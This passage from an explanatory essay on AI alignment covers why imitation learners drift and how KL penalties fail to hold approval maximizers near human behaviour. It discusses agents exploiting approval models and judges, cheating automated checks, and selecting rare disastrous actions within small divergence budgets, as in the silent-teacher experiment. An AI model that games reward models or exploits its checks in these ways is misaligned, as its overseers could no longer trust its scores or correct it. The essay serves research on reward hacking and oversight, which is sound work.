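The theorem covers imitators whose actions vary smoothly with the current situation, apart from random noise that is the same everywhere. It does not cover common methods in robotics. In the simulation, a diffusion policy, which can represent several distinct ways of acting, accumulated less error than a standard network. Having it predict four or eight actions at a time and carry them out without new observations in between reduced the error further. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary imitation works well if the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently varied.

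*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies, predicting actions in groups and collecting more exploratory demonstrations. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself may be unstable, as when a robot balances a pole, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in errors.

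### Copying a sign of the action instead of its cause

Even an imitator that makes no visible errors on the human's data can have learned the wrong rule. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light alone, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the network is driving, only its own braking can turn on the light, so it never starts to brake, even for a pedestrian the human would have stopped for. If the images had left out the dashboard, the network would have had to learn about pedestrians.

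An imitator can pick up the same false clue from its own history, because people usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game with two networks, only one of which saw the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen human driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
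| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information predicted the human better but drove much worse, so a developer who chose between the two networks by their accuracy on recorded driving would have chosen the worse driver. The standard test of an approval model can mislead developers in a similar way.

De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act on any combination of possible causes, then finding out which combination is right. They can ask the human about the situations where the combinations disagree most, which takes far fewer questions than DAgger. They can also let the network act and keep the combination that earns the most reward. This second method doesn't rely on imitation alone, because it uses reward to choose among imitators.

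*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that needs only recordings and handles the special case in which the imitator repeats its previous action, but the wider problem persists. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), driving networks still learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and some general-purpose robot policies link actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Apart from asking the human during training, which is laborious, each case has needed its own fix. Researchers also disagree about the diagnosis, and some blame the shift to unfamiliar situations instead of confusion about causes.

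### Treating its own actions as evidence

An imitator can go wrong even if it has unlimited data and predicts the human perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. An imitator learns from recordings of the expert's choices and their results, but is not told where the prize is. Each box is the right one in half the recordings, so the imitator picks one at random. But the box the expert opened always contained the prize, so after opening box 1, the imitator predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

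The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew its location. The imitator chooses without that information, so its choice is not evidence about the prize. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as evidence *self-delusion*.

An imitator's error can build up over many steps. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, an expert plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should lower its estimated probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. But if it treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, the estimate rises to 33%. In one run of 20 rounds, an imitator that made this mistake played the same wrong machine 19 times.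 When Ortega and colleagues made the imitator learn only from the results of its actions, it found the best machine in all three runs they show.

The guarantee of Foster, Block and Misra does not help here, because the expert acts on information that the imitator never sees. A larger model and more recordings don't help either. Training does help if the imitator acts first and the expert then reveals what they would have done. This requires a live expert, as DAgger does, but for a different reason. An imitator that predicted the expert exactly in every situation would not need DAgger, but it would still be subject to self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues described it as an open problem to learn to avoid self-delusion from recordings alone.

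The same thing can happen to a language model when it treats its own earlier words as if a well-informed person had written them. In an imagined conversation, a restaurant's AI system says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. It agrees when the customer corrects it, but gives the same wrong answer the next time the customer asks. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the rest of the conversation gives enough information about what the human knew. It should be worst when the model has little other information.

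### Drift in long language-model runs

Measurements of language models show a related effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn.

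If a model's accuracy stayed at 99% per step, it would have an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% it would have the same chance of finishing 693. But accuracy fell as the runs went on. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than an even chance of finishing 15 turns without an error.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When those answers were all correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more of them were wrong, the less accurate the models became, and making the models larger did not solve this. They suggest that a model trained to predict the next token continues the pattern in its earlier answers, errors included. This is a reasonable way to predict a person, since someone who has got most of their sums wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. But it means that an imitator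 that makes mistakes starts to imitate a less competent person.

The versions of the Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning, which were trained with reinforcement learning, did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Or removing their earlier reasoning from the history may have protected them, because they had to work out each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without such training, so the second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the difference.

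Drift also occurs in agents on longer tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the first error tended to come early in a run and that accuracy per step never recovered. In 21% of runs, the agent at some point produced output that the software could not read as an action, and this became more common as the runs got longer. Most such agents have had both kinds of training, so their failures can't be attributed to imitation alone.

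A model can recover from some errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that a single wrong token is fatal if the output must match a target exactly, but that in most language tasks the model fails only when it commits to a meaning from which it can't get back to the right one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, concludes that steadily compounding errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established law. The evidence it reviews suggests that runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

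### Undirected and selected errors

Imitators therefore leave the range of human behaviour, and over a long run they may be more likely than not to do so. The argument against approval maximizers still holds, because the two agents make different kinds of errors. An imitator's drift doesn't favour actions that an approval model rates highly, or that achieve anything in particular. The kart fell off the track, Mario stood against an obstacle, and the language-model agents wrote commands that no program could read. These are failures of competence, and most of them are easy to notice. An approval maximizer takes an adversarial action *because* the approval model overrates it, and may carry it out very competently.

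Even an imitator that has drifted so far that it acts at random is unlikely to take a rare disastrous action. If one in 100,000 actions is disastrous, such an imitator would take a disastrous action in about 0.1% of 100-step runs. If the approval model scores disastrous actions highest, an approval maximizer that compares 60,000 random actions at each step would take one at about 45% of steps.

A policy that learns by reinforcement learning against an approval model is trained on the situations its own actions lead to, so it can learn to recover from its mistakes. An approval maximizer may therefore drift less than an imitator, but be more likely to reach actions that its approval model scores incorrectly.

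Undirected errors do little harm only where acting incompetently does little harm. In Simchowitz's stable system, doing nothing was safer than imitating, but a car at motorway speed or a surgical robot halfway through an operation has no such safe default. Many of the available actions in these cases are disastrous, so an agent can take one without searching for it. DAgger's guarantee is also weakest here, because the human can't undo the mistake.

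An undirected error can also leave the imitator's skills intact. The network that relied on the brake light could stay in its lane and corner well, yet still hit the pedestrian. It and every copy of it would make the same mistake every time. An imitator that has deluded itself about where the prize is could also carry out a long, capable plan based on that false belief. These errors weren't selected for a high score, but they don't look like the aimless failure that makes drift easy to catch.

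The difference disappears if something else selects among the imitator's errors. Developers may have an agent grade its own work and continue until the grade is good enough. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security in language-model agents, warns that when imperfect scores like these guide an agent's progress, accumulated errors can turn into optimization of the score at the expense of the real goal. The agent then drifts into unusual actions and keeps the ones that score well, much as best-of-n sampling keeps the output an approval model rates highest. An attacker can also select among the errors by trying many inputs until one leads the imitator into a situation where its mistakes are useful to the attacker.

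## Holding an approval maximizer close to human behaviour

Developers use a KL penalty to keep an approval maximizer close to its reference policy, which is usually an imitator. If the penalty works as hoped, the agent finds actions the overseer rates highly and still does only what a person might do. Whether it works depends on how the penalty weighs an action's high score against a low probability that a human would take it.

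### What the penalty makes the agent do

Training with the penalty maximizes average predicted approval minus τ times the KL divergence. Let p be an action's probability under the reference policy and q its probability under the trained one. Moving a little probability from action B to action A gains the difference between their scores and costs τ × [ln(q_A/p_A) − ln(q_B/p_B)]. Under the best policy no such move can help, so the gain equals the cost for every pair of actions. The quantity score − τ ln(q/p) must therefore be the same for all of them, which gives

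q = p × e^(score/τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of p × e^(score/τ) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose people take some action once in a million decisions, and the approval model scores it 20 points above everything else. At τ = 1, the formula multiplies the action's odds by e^20, or about 485 million, and the agent takes it 99.8% of the time. At τ = 2, the multiplier is e^10, or about 22,000, and the agent takes it about 2% of the time, which is still more than 20,000 times the human rate.

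The action becomes the usual choice once its lead exceeds τ × ln(1/p), which is 13.8 points here at τ = 1. Rarity gives little protection because this threshold grows logarithmically, so an action a thousand times rarer needs a lead only 6.9 points larger. The penalty rules out an action only if the reference policy gives it zero probability.

Some developers limit the divergence instead of penalizing it. A limit of 0.1 nats would keep the probability of the one-in-a-million action below about 1.2%, whatever its score. A limit of 1 nat would allow up to 9.5%, and 10 nats would allow up to 76%.

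Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a way of updating beliefs, with the reference policy as the prior and the score as the evidence. They argue that the penalty is needed even with a perfect approval model, because without it the best policy would give the same top-scoring reply every time. Their reading also shows that the protection can fail, because the formula makes no allowance for the approval model being wrong. At τ = 1, even a mistaken 20-point lead counts as evidence of 485 million to one.

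The earlier example, in which one candidate in 10,000 scores +8 but has a true value of −10, shows how sensitive the result is to τ:

| τ | Chance of choosing the rare action | Average predicted approval | Average actual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.3% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9.9% | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 7.8 | −9.3 |

With a suitable penalty, the approval maximizer does better than the imitator, whose average is zero, but with a penalty one-third as strong it does far worse. Even the best setting gains much less than the 1.7 that best-of-n reached with about 200 candidates. Best-of-n can make an action at most n times as probable as it was, whereas the penalized policy at τ = 0.5 makes the rare action about 9,400 times as probable.

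### When extreme errors are common

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when scores are *heavy-tailed*, a KL penalty can fail even if the policy hardly changes. Scores are heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). A power law has heavy tails, for example, while a normal distribution has light ones.

If scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy beats the target while staying within the limit. The theorem covers language models because each token extends the text and the score depends only on the finished text. It holds even if the errors depend on the true values. If the true values are light-tailed, then as the KL divergence approaches zero, the average true value of these policies approaches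 a value no higher than the reference policy's average.

A power law shows how this works. Let the chance of a score above t be 1/t³, and let the policy produce such scores with probability 10/t, otherwise behaving like the reference policy. Each row below raises average predicted approval by about 15 points:

| Scores the policy seeks | Frequency under the reference policy | Frequency under the new policy | KL divergence (nats) |
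|---|---|---|---|
| above 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 |
| above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| above 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 |
| above 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, a policy 0.15 nats away could gain at most 0.55 points.

The "catastrophe" in the title is that optimization achieves nothing, since a policy this close to the imitator acts like it almost all the time. But in the last row, once in every 100,000 decisions, the agent takes an action that the imitator would effectively never take. If one of those actions could do irreversible harm, a low average divergence is not enough to make the agent safe.

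Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would find these policies. They think that with a fixed penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, possibly with real gains. They worry more about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a set level. Once average scores are very high, a policy gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary replies, so they expect actual approval to end up near the imitator's level.

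Bounding the scores prevents this failure. If all scores lie within a range B, the formula can't make any action more than e^(B/τ) times as probable as before. But a bound can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. Clipping its rewards would make a ruinous loss count the same as a large one.

They also tested whether real approval models have heavy tails, using a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

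Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's text, and its probability under the chat model was about e^−1,340. Using it 1% of the time would add 13.4 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A KL penalty easily prevents this, which supports the earlier suggestion that a human-like starting point protects ordinary training from gibberish. However, the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2,000 possible sequences, and Zhang and colleagues later found high-scoring gibberish for other approval models.

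Light tails are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty eventually raises actual approval without limit if errors and true values are both light-tailed and *independent*, and true values have no upper limit. Yet actual approval fell in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on the true values, so that replies the model overrated also tended to be bad.

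In their example, the true values of replies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The approval model is exactly right about replies worth less than −1 or more than 1, but makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on those in between. It is right on average at every level of quality. Yet as an agent demands ever higher scores, the average true value of the replies it picks approaches zero, because extreme scores come much more often from overestimates of mediocre replies than from excellent ones.

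### How a maximizer uses an imitator's doubt

The reference policy used so far is an imitator that only predicts human behaviour. Even if the imitator is close to the human and the agent is close to the imitator, the agent can do things the human never would.

The earlier imitator is 0.01 nats from human behaviour and gives 1% of its probability to actions no human takes. An agent that always takes those actions, in the proportions the imitator gives them, is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the imitator, but its divergence from the human is infinite. In general, such an agent is ln(1/δ) nats from the imitator, where δ is the probability the imitator gives to non-human actions, which the earlier cap limits. Improving the imitator until δ is a hundred times smaller increases this distance by only another 4.6 nats.

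An imitator's undirected errors may do little harm on their own, but an approval maximizer that stays close to the imitator can select some of those errors and make them common.

As Cohen and colleagues point out, even an ideal imitator leaves room for this in new situations. In the earlier power-cut example, the imitator gave a weight of about one in a million to the hypothesis that people would start maximizing some simple score. An optimizer can adopt that behaviour when the power cut comes, which adds about 14 nats of divergence from the imitator. From then on, the imitator also gives the behaviour high probability, so continuing it adds almost no further divergence.

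Their theorem makes this general. Suppose a new kind of event occurs. Then for any value below the maximum the agent could achieve, some policy exceeds it and satisfies

KL(policy ‖ imitator), in bits < bits to describe the score + bits to describe the event + bits to specify the target value + a constant

The third term describes the product of the target and the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and this product could be complicated. The bound does not depend on how long the agent runs afterwards or on how trustworthy the recorded humans were. More data raises the bound only extremely slowly.

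The theorem is about an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis, which no real language model does. It also assumes that near-maximal scores are dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get them is to take control of the reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested whether a real optimizer could redirect an imitator towards simple, unlikely behaviour.

They used Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, to simulate conversations between a teacher and a student. The agent wrote the teacher's lines, starting from Mixtral's predictions, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent learned to maximize the total over 256 tokens. They designed the agent to guarantee that the whole conversation stayed within 10 or 20 nats of Mixtral, because a fixed penalty for diverging from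 Mixtral had been hard to tune. The penalty either became irrelevant once the agent found a strategy that scored well enough, or was so strong that the agent never improved.

The agent learned to say nothing. A silent teacher led to a silent student, and the rating model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent spent much of its KL budget on its first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 20 nats, it also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. GPT-3.5 compared the teachers' behaviour:

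| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent was probably further from the people in the training data than from Mixtral. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the agent gave empty replies about as often with 10 nats and more often with 20. A limit that looks strict per token, here less than 0.1 nats, can therefore permit a complete change of behaviour.

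The experiment supports part of the theory, since the optimizer exploited a simple pattern that the imitator gave a low but nonzero probability. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing the score, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the *best-scoring* behaviour tends to be simple. The rating model was also a crude measure of sentiment, and a better approval model would have given silence a lower score.

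Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy with the cautious imitator described earlier, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human assigns to it. If one of those models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does, so an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the real human. In the earlier meeting example, the agent could neither decline nor ignore the invitation, however high either action scored.

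The cautious imitator still needs a human on call and far too much computation. An ensemble of models could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one when mistakes could be catastrophic. The guarantee covers only actions the human would *never* take. If the human takes a disastrous action once in a million decisions, a 14-nat budget lets the agent take it every time.

### A distance that counts rare actions more heavily

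*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) suggests measuring distance from the reference policy with χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead of KL divergence. χ² divergence is the average of q/p − 1 over the actions the new policy takes, where q is the new policy's probability of an action and p is the reference policy's. KL divergence averages the *logarithm* of q/p, so it grows slowly as an action becomes more unusual. Always choosing an action that the reference policy takes one time in 10,000 gives a KL divergence of 9.2 nats, but a χ² divergence of about 10,000. In the power-law table above, KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 nats, while χ² divergence rises from about 10,000 to 100 million.

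The change gives developers a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between predicted and actual approval under the reference policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in actual approval ≥ (1/r) × [gain in predicted approval − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

If the right-hand side is positive, actual approval must have risen. For the rare action that scores +8, r is 0.70, and always choosing it makes the square root about 71. The predicted gain is less than 6 standard deviations, so the bound gives no assurance that the action is good. Developers can apply the bound without knowing that the action exists, but they need an estimate of r. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct problems in which a better policy exists but the bound can never show that it is better.

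Laidlaw and colleagues' second change is to compare the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes in each one. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose almost the same actions as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Small differences accumulate in the same way when an agent imitates a human. They prove that a broad family of penalties that compare only the actions in each situation, including the usual KL penalty, cannot guarantee an improvement in general.

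They tested the penalties in four realistic tasks and a simple grid world. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) for the realistic tasks. In the chatbot task, a larger approval model supplied the true reward.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
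| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the collapse in all four tasks. For the chatbot, it did nearly as well as χ², and the gap was smaller than the variation between KL runs. When a language model writes a single reply, comparing situations adds nothing, because the only situation is the request and the text so far. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

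Each figure comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest *true* reward, so the conditions are favourable for every penalty. Developers who could measure true reward reliably would have much less need for a penalty.

### Penalties in recent training runs

The chatbot result is evidence that staying close to an imitator can prevent serious overoptimization. Recent experiments give less reason to think that the usual KL penalty increases actual approval. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against a judge that did not reason before scoring learned to exploit it. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 left them with similar faults, according to a stronger judge. Gao likewise found that, at a given divergence, the penalty raised predicted approval but not the gold score.

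A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to human behaviour. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), increasing the penalty's weight kept a summarizing model at lower divergences but also limited its exploration. A method that held back updates only where the approval model seemed unreliable reached a higher peak gold score, at a moderate divergence. The KL penalty doesn't take the approval model's reliability into account, and it discourages a good reply that people rarely write as much as an equally rare bad one.

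The penalty can also preserve faults in the reference policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a small experiment that used automatic checks instead of an approval model. Training was reducing the share of answers that cheated the checks, but a strong penalty cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Another approach moves the reference policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy worked better than a fixed penalty. It also worked better than a penalty that weakened on a schedule, even though the two should in theory lead to the same policies. The paper's explanation is that a recent reference keeps the policy in a region where the approval model has proved reliable.

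But each replacement also moves the reference further from human behaviour. By the formula, two rounds at τ = 2 have the same effect as one round at τ = 1, so the probability of the one-in-a-million action rises from about 2% after the first round to 99.8% after the second, though neither round looks like a large departure from its own reference.

A very small, fixed KL budget avoids this but gives up much of the benefit of optimization. Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of useful comparisons, up to 12.6 nats for 300,000 comparisons. With that budget, an agent could take a one-in-a-million action more than 90% of the time.
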